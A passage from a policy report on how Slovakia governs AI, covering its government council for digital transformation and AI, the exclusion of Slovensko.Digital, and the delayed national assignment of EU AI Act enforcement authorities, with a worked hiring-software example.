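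Fitoš, one of the council's deputy chairs, warned against "goldplating", or adding national requirements to EU rules. Ivan Ivančin, then MIRRI's state secretary for informatization, agreed and said the ministry wanted to stop it. The data protection office did not have enough staff to supervise the new rules. The council then voted 26 to 0 to take note of the information and made no recommendations.

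Slovensko.Digital's representative, Ľubor Illek, was the most persistent critic at the same meeting. He complained that national planning for state IT had stalled for two years while MIRRI worked on its plan for the EU's Digital Decade, and that the plan had no real measures for two of its three e-government targets. He said he would not vote for the resolution without a real solution, but the minutes again record 26 votes in favour, none against and no abstentions. Illek also asked about the long-delayed law on data, and a ministry official replied that it was not in that year's legislative plan.

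The council gave outsiders a way to raise subjects with the ministries. At a later meeting, recorded in MIRRI's *Zaznam XXVIII. zasadnutie RV SR* (2025), Slovensko.Digital had its own item on opening the state's application interfaces, which let other software exchange data with public systems. MIRRI put a change to the council's statute on the same agenda.

### The council for digital transformation and AI

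On 8 April 2026, the government replaced the old council with the Government Council for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence, as MIRRI had proposed. According to TASR's *Government to Set-up New Council for Digital Transformation and AI* (2026), the main differences were that the new council would also help set the priorities of Slovakia's digital policy and check whether bills on digital matters complement each other.

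The council's full rules, set out in MIRRI's *Štatút Rady vlády Slovenskej republiky pre digitálnu transformáciu a umelú inteligenciu* (2026), describe it as the top coordinating body for digital policy and include AI in its general remit. But none of its five listed tasks mentions AI, even though the council's new name does. Most of the tasks concern the digitalization of public administration, the EU's single digital market and the digital economy.

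The council is larger and has a wider membership. It has 42 voting seats:

| Group | Voting seats |
|---|---|
| Ministries and other national state bodies, including the chair | 29 |
| IT Association of Slovakia | 1 |
| Employers' and industry associations | 3 |
| Towns, municipalities and regions | 3 |
| Civic groups working on IT or digital policy | 3 |
| Universities and the Slovak Academy of Sciences | 2 |
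| Trade unions | 1 |

The AI Plenipotentiary is a non-voting member of the council. The state secretary responsible for MIRRI's digital agenda is its first deputy chair and has a vote.

The minister for investments chairs the council, sets its agenda, and appoints and dismisses its members. The members' organisations nominate them for four-year terms. MIRRI pays the council's costs and supplies its secretary. The council must meet at least twice a year and decides by a majority of those present, with the chair's vote breaking a tie. In written votes, members who do not respond are still counted as consenting.

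The council's resolutions are only recommendations, which the chair presents to the government. Ministries keep all their existing powers, so a minister who wants to continue buying AI separately can vote against a joint approach and, if outvoted, carry on as before. The council could still help find duplicate projects early, which does not require authority over ministries.

### The dispute over Slovensko.Digital

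Slovensko.Digital lost its place in the change. Teraz.sk's *Rezort investícií nepozval Slovensko.Digital do novej rady pre AI* reported on 12 November 2026 that MIRRI had not invited the group to the new council. The ministry explained that the council would focus on AI and the digital agenda, not on e-government.

This explanation does not fit the council's statute. The first task it lists is to coordinate the digitalization of public administration, particularly electronic services for people and companies, which is what e-government normally means. TASR had also reported in April that the council would deal with e-government systems. The three civic seats are for groups active in information technology or the digital agenda, which clearly include Slovensko.Digital.

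The group had criticised the minister, Samuel Migaľ, over what it considered a lack of transparency in the modernisation of Slovensko.sk, the state's main portal for online services, according to Cedar News' *Migaľ má so Slovensko.Digital ďalší konflikt. Kvôli miestu v rade vlády* (2026), a repost from the technology site Živé.sk. This does not prove that he excluded the group for its criticism. But the statute names the business associations that get seats and does not name the three civic groups, so a minister has far more discretion over which civic groups to include.

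Slovensko.Digital can still publish its criticism, and the council's members can invite guests without a vote. But Slovensko.Digital has lost a regular opportunity to question officials in front of the other ministries and have their answers put in the minutes.

### Ties to research and industry

The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), an independent research institute in Bratislava, has mainly supplied the ministry with expertise. Podroužek works there on putting ethical principles into practice, and his team works with companies to assess the ethics of AI projects. His membership of CERAI gave the ministry access to that experience. The AI Vision's introduction opens with a quotation from Mária Bieliková, who co-founded the institute.

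MIRRI has also budgeted membership fees for the association behind AIslovakIA, and it built a website with the platform. According to the OECD database entry *MIRRI Information hub for artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), the site collects AI laws, policy documents, events and study programmes that had been scattered across institutions' websites. It fulfils one of the smaller measures in the 2023–2026 action plan. AIslovakIA and the ministry also draw on some of the same people. Takáč, for example, has sat on both AIslovakIA's scientific board and CERAI. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small country, but it means that advice from the two bodies may not always be independent.

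MIRRI wants a closer exchange with the innovation hubs. Under the AI Vision, the hubs would test AI systems for the state and share what they learned. In return, they would give Slovak companies the state's AI models, cleaned data and access to computing power. The hubs already offer courses, but the state has to produce the models and clean the data before the hubs can distribute them. Universities would help with the Slovak text corpus, and MIRRI also wanted to explore working with them to develop AI tools for public offices.

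Among groups outside the state, business has the strongest formal position. The IT Association's president has kept the post of deputy chair in the new council. The association gives the ministry figures as well as opinions. In February 2024, Fitoš said that the association's estimate of the money available for the Digital Decade targets was about half of MIRRI's, and Ivančin agreed that they needed to compare methods. Such checks are valuable, but the association also represents the industry that sells systems to the state, which is a good reason to include critics without commercial interests in the same discussions.

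### The education ministry's AI centres

The education ministry, not MIRRI, runs the projects to create two new AI competence centres, at the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava and the Technical University of Košice. The EU funds them through Programme Slovakia. The education ministry put the investment at €12 million, about eight times the total of MIRRI's costed AI measures for 2023–2026.

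The centres are meant to train students and staff, modernise degree courses, and give universities in every region access to AI technology and expertise. They are also meant to serve as a national platform for coordination and teaching methods, and to connect universities with companies. This last role overlaps with AIslovakIA and the innovation hubs, which already connect research with business. The education ministry has also opened two funding calls worth more than €20 million for university education in AI and other strategic technologies.

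Other university projects are also growing. *AI initiatives from Slovak Republic*, a list in the OECD's policy database, includes InnovAIte Slovakia, a group of regional research hubs that work with local industry, and 22 AI degree programmes at six universities. MIRRI can invite the universities' representative to its council, but the universities deal with Tomáš Drucker's ministry on the competence centres.

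## How Slovakia is assigning the enforcement of the EU AI Act

The authorities that enforce the EU AI Act can order a company to change an AI system or withdraw it from the market, and they can fine the company. Slovakia's AI advisory bodies cannot stop anyone from using AI. Slovakia missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming its enforcement authorities, and MIRRI's plans for who should enforce the Act have since changed at least twice.

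### Slovakia in the negotiations

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and MIRRI coordinated Slovakia's response. It is hard to identify anything in the final text that Slovakia won or lost. The ambassadors of all 27 member states, including Slovakia's, endorsed the compromise on 2 February 2024.

MIRRI's own attitude is clearer from that month's meeting of the digitalization council, where its state secretary agreed with business that Slovakia should not add national requirements to EU rules. This agreement has limited significance because the Act already sets most of what companies must do and mainly leaves each state to decide who checks them. The ministry also wanted the Slovak law to cover more than enforcement. According to ITAPA's *Rozvoj AI v podmienkach Slovenska*, the ministry's working group aimed to set clear rules for AI in public administration.

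Prime Minister Fico has taken a tougher line in public. On 13 November 2026 he said that AI must be strictly regulated, as Teraz.sk's *Fico* (2026) reported. His government's law on supervision was due to take effect seven weeks later.

### What the Act requires of each state

The Act uses the same method of enforcement as product safety law, under which national inspectors check goods already on sale. A market surveillance authority does this for AI systems. It accepts complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach and can examine a provider's documents, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

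A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems. Most high-risk software does not need an outside certificate. The requirement mainly affects some biometric systems, along with products such as medical devices that already needed outside testing.

A state with several market surveillance authorities must make one of them the single contact point for the public, the Commission and other states. By 2 November 2024, each state also had to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. These bodies can demand the documentation of high-risk systems, but in that role they cannot impose fines under the Act.

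Member states have a lot of freedom in how they arrange enforcement. In Cyprus one commissioner does everything, while Finland divided the work among existing authorities (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. A Slovak authority would therefore not inspect such a model itself, but it would be responsible for a hiring tool that a Slovak company built on one.

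Each state also writes penalties into its own law, within limits that the Act sets:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned AI system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. Each member state decides to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies. This decision matters in Slovakia because MIRRI wants AI assistants across the public administration.

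### From MIRRI to a new office and back

On 2 November 2024, the last day allowed, Slovakia named two fundamental rights bodies under the AI Act: the Public Defender of Rights (the country's ombudsman) and the Office for Personal Data Protection.

Slovakia took much longer to name the supervisors. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found no public information about its plans as of 23 July 2025, ten days before the deadline. A draft went to other ministries for comment on 1 August. It mainly named the authorities and set penalties, but also included some provisions on companies that operate high-risk systems. The lawyer Maschkanova explained in *AI Legislative Guide* that MIRRI would have had the main responsibility, alongside the National Security Authority for cybersecurity and the data protection office in its own field.

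That draft was to take effect on 1 January 2026, although other ministries had only just received it, and the date passed without a Slovak AI act. A smaller change did take effect that day, an amendment to the law on product conformity that refers to some duties in the EU AI Act and adds penalties for breaking them. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Slovakia* presents this as part of a wider approach in which existing supervisors, from the Slovak Trade Inspection to the central bank, deal with AI in their ordinary work. The guide needs some caution, since it also lists a separate national AI strategy from 2019, which Slovakia did not have. Product law is most useful for AI built into regulated goods and probably does little about software that an employer uses to choose staff.

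MIRRI's next attempt, in early 2026, was the broader bill (LP/2026/17), which also covers the EU's Data Act and Data Governance Act. The lead supervisor would no longer be MIRRI but an Office of Digital Integrity, which would be both the market surveillance authority and the single contact point. No existing Slovak authority had that name. As of 17 June, the Future of Life Institute listed two more supervisors for particular sectors, the data protection office and the Ministry of Justice. The Office for Standardisation, Metrology and Testing was to be the notifying authority.

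Two months later the ministry again had a central role. In mid-August the bill was on its way to the government's Legislative Council, which reviews drafts before the cabinet sees them, according to Teraz.sk's *MIRRI* (2026). The government took up the bill on 26 August, and Teraz.sk reported that MIRRI was to coordinate supervision of AI.

It is not clear what this meant for the Office of Digital Integrity. The government may have dropped it, which would fit a year of budget cuts, since a new authority needs a head, staff and premises. Or it may have kept the Office as an inspector, with MIRRI coordinating it and the other inspectors. The difference would matter to anyone with a complaint against the ministry.

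The law was to apply from 1 January 2027, a year later than the date in the first draft and 17 months after the EU's deadline. Parliament has to pass a bill in three readings, and the president then has 15 days to sign it or send it back. In early December it was still uncertain whether the law would be ready in time.

In September the chairman of ZMOS, the association of Slovak towns and municipalities, argued that a single separate law could not deal with AI, according to Teraz.sk's *ZMOS* (2026). His argument has some merit, because a law that mostly assigns supervisors would not establish who is liable when a town hall's software gets a decision wrong.

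### Late, like most of the EU

Slovakia was far from alone in missing the deadline. Pinto counted 21 states that had not submitted an implementing law shortly before it. By 17 June 2026, nine states had named both kinds of authority, six had named neither, and Slovakia was among the twelve in between, by the Future of Life Institute's count. Its neighbours in the EU chose quite different supervisors:

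| Country | Main supervisor | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | MIRRI as coordinator | Government took up the bill on 26 August 2026 |
| Czechia | Telecommunication Office | Government approved the bill on 9 November 2026 |
| Poland | A new Commission on Development and Safety of AI | Lower house passed the bill on 11 June 2026 |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | Appointed by decree in 2025 |
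| Austria | Not yet named | No authority in place in June 2026 |

The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that names no authority, and the case can go to the EU's Court of Justice. Because so many states were late, Slovakia was less likely to be singled out. The Commission's list of contact points has a blank next to Slovakia and 18 other states. A blank is weak evidence of delay, since one of those states is Denmark, whose law took effect on the day of the deadline.

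Czechia is the most useful comparison because its government was about eleven weeks behind Slovakia's but had settled more of the practical questions. The industry ministry expected the law to cost more than 207 million korunas (roughly €8.5 million) up to 2028 and to require at least 24 new posts at the telecoms regulator, according to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026). The ministry also announced that the regulator will be able to ask a company to correct a breach before starting proceedings, and will drop the matter if the company complies (MPO, 2026). This is a sensible way to treat small firms that are new to the rules, provided the regulator has enough staff to check the corrections.

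Slovakia's delay has also done less harm than it might have, because the EU moved its own deadlines. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission then proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under it, the duties would apply to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were available, and to AI in regulated products after twelve months. Without that confirmation, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products, according to epravo.cz's *Digital omnibus o AI*.

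The compromise text kept a delay for high-risk systems. It also eased some duties, extended support for smaller companies and banned some misuses of generative AI, as epravo.cz's *AI omnibus* (2026) explained in June. The European Parliament voted on the amendment on 16 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

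But the extra time does not cover the Act's original bans, which have applied since February 2025, or the provisions on fines for breaking them, which have applied since August 2025. A Slovak company that rated people by their social behaviour in 2026 could have been breaking EU law while the state was still deciding which office should investigate.

### The Public Defender's objections

The Public Defender of Rights (Verejný ochranca práv) complained that nobody had discussed his new role with him before the 2024 notification. He made the complaint in *Pripomienky verejného ochrancu práv k návrhu zákona o umelej inteligencii* (2026), his formal comments on LP/2026/17. He marked his main objections as fundamental, which means that a Slovak ministry normally has to discuss them with him if it does not accept them.

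The largest problem is his mandate. Slovak law lets him examine how public authorities act, decide or fail to act, but it excludes some of them, including courts, prosecutors and police investigators, and gives him no powers over private companies. The EU's high-risk list, however, includes systems used in banking, insurance, law enforcement and the courts. The Act lets him request documents only within his existing jurisdiction, so the notification did not extend it.

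He suggested involving the Slovak National Centre for Human Rights and the commissioners for children and for people with disabilities, and defining each body's task. This looks like his easiest objection to meet, because states can update their lists of authorities. The Commission lists 20 authorities each for Belgium, Germany and Spain, but two for Slovakia. Having only two leaves obvious gaps because one of them cannot investigate private firms, though a longer list would not guarantee good protection.

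He also asked what would happen if the Office of Digital Integrity itself violated someone's rights, for example by ignoring a serious complaint. The office would fall within his mandate as a public authority, but the bill contained no procedure for checking the quality of its supervision or means of correcting it. It also did not specify how he and the supervisors would work together, although he needs them to arrange technical tests of a system.

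Funding was another concern, because the bill's budget analysis left out his office. He expected to need specialists in law and AI, secure equipment for confidential documents, training and outside experts, but gave no total because the extent of his role was still unclear. He warned that without these resources, the new task would not be carried out in practice. In October 2024, two weeks before the notification, the justice ministry had similarly predicted more paperwork and changes to existing procedures.

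Any institution given a new task will ask for more staff, so the budget request alone would reveal little. The complaint about procedure is stronger because money would not fix it. If MIRRI is now to coordinate supervision, it has even more reason to respond, because the question of who checks the supervisor would then apply to MIRRI itself. It is uncertain how far MIRRI changed the bill in response.

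### One hiring program and its supervisors

Suppose a small software company in Žilina sells a car-parts factory a program that ranks job applications. The Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Because the program evaluates individual people, the company cannot use the exemption for systems that do only minor preparatory work.

Before selling the hiring program, the company has to assess the risks, check its training data for bias and write technical documentation. The program must also log events automatically while it runs, according to *Akt o umelej inteligencii*, a guide from the Slovak standards office (ÚNMS SR). The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself and enters the program in an EU database. Hiring software needs no outside certificate, so the standards office, as notifying authority, would have no role.

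The factory has duties too. It must tell applicants that it uses the system and appoint a trained person to oversee it, with the authority to overrule the ranking.

Suppose the program consistently ranks women over 50 near the bottom, and one of them complains. Her complaint would have gone to the Office of Digital Integrity under the June version of the bill, but under the August version it would presumably go to MIRRI or a supervisor that MIRRI coordinates. That authority could examine the company's documentation and data, order a correction and, if necessary, have the program withdrawn. With an annual turnover of €4 million, the company could be fined up to €120,000, or 3% of its turnover.

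The two fundamental rights bodies would be of limited use to her. The Public Defender has no power over the factory because it is a private company. The data protection office could examine how the factory handled her personal data, but age and sex discrimination is not its main field. The National Centre for Human Rights, which deals with equal treatment, would be the natural body to help, but it is not among the bodies Slovakia notified. If a ministry had used the same program to choose civil servants, the Public Defender could have intervened.

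If the high-risk duties start on the latest date in the Commission's proposal, she could not rely on them before 2 December 2027. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider later changes their design significantly. Until the duties begin, her best protection would be data protection and anti-discrimination law, which apply whether or not the factory uses AI.

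### Whether MIRRI can supervise AI independently

The Act requires national authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have enough money and staff. This does not clearly rule out a ministry as the supervisor of most systems. Hungary gave the work to a minister, and Ireland made a minister its single contact point until a planned national AI office could take over. The rules are stricter for sensitive uses such as policing, migration and the courts, where the supervisor must be a data protection authority or an equally independent body. The June draft's choice of the Justice Ministry would be hard to defend if the ministry's sector was the courts.

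The data protection authorities, through their joint board, drew attention to problems of oversight and coordination where AI supervision is closely tied to personal data (EDPB, 2024). They have an interest in how supervision is arranged, but the hiring case shows why AI and data protection supervisors need to cooperate.

One practical reason to choose MIRRI is that it already has people who know the Act. A new authority would compete with it for the same few specialists, and the data protection office was short of staff for this work in 2024. MIRRI could also start sooner than a new authority, which matters because Slovakia is already late.

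But MIRRI does have a conflict of interest, because much of its digital policy depends on getting more people to use AI. Its AI Vision described AI as critical infrastructure on a par with the electricity grid. Radoslav Štefánek, the AI Plenipotentiary and then also a state secretary at the ministry, said the document would help bring AI into public administration, businesses and wider society, TASR reported. MIRRI also plans to develop AI itself, in the AI CyberLab.

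The plans for vouchers and central purchasing would make the conflict more direct. If the factory in Žilina had bought its hiring program with a MIRRI voucher, the ministry would be investigating a product it had helped pay for. If MIRRI had chosen the program for the whole administration, an official who found it unlawful would be criticising their own minister's decision. The official might still do the job properly, but the applicant would have good reason to doubt it.

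A ministry that only forwards complaints, collects reports and communicates with EU institutions has little opportunity to protect its own projects. The risk is much greater when it also decides which systems to inspect and whom to fine. The simplest safeguard would be for the law to assign any case about a system that MIRRI bought, built or subsidised to another authority with the staff to handle it. The Public Defender could still examine the ministry's conduct, but can only recommend changes.
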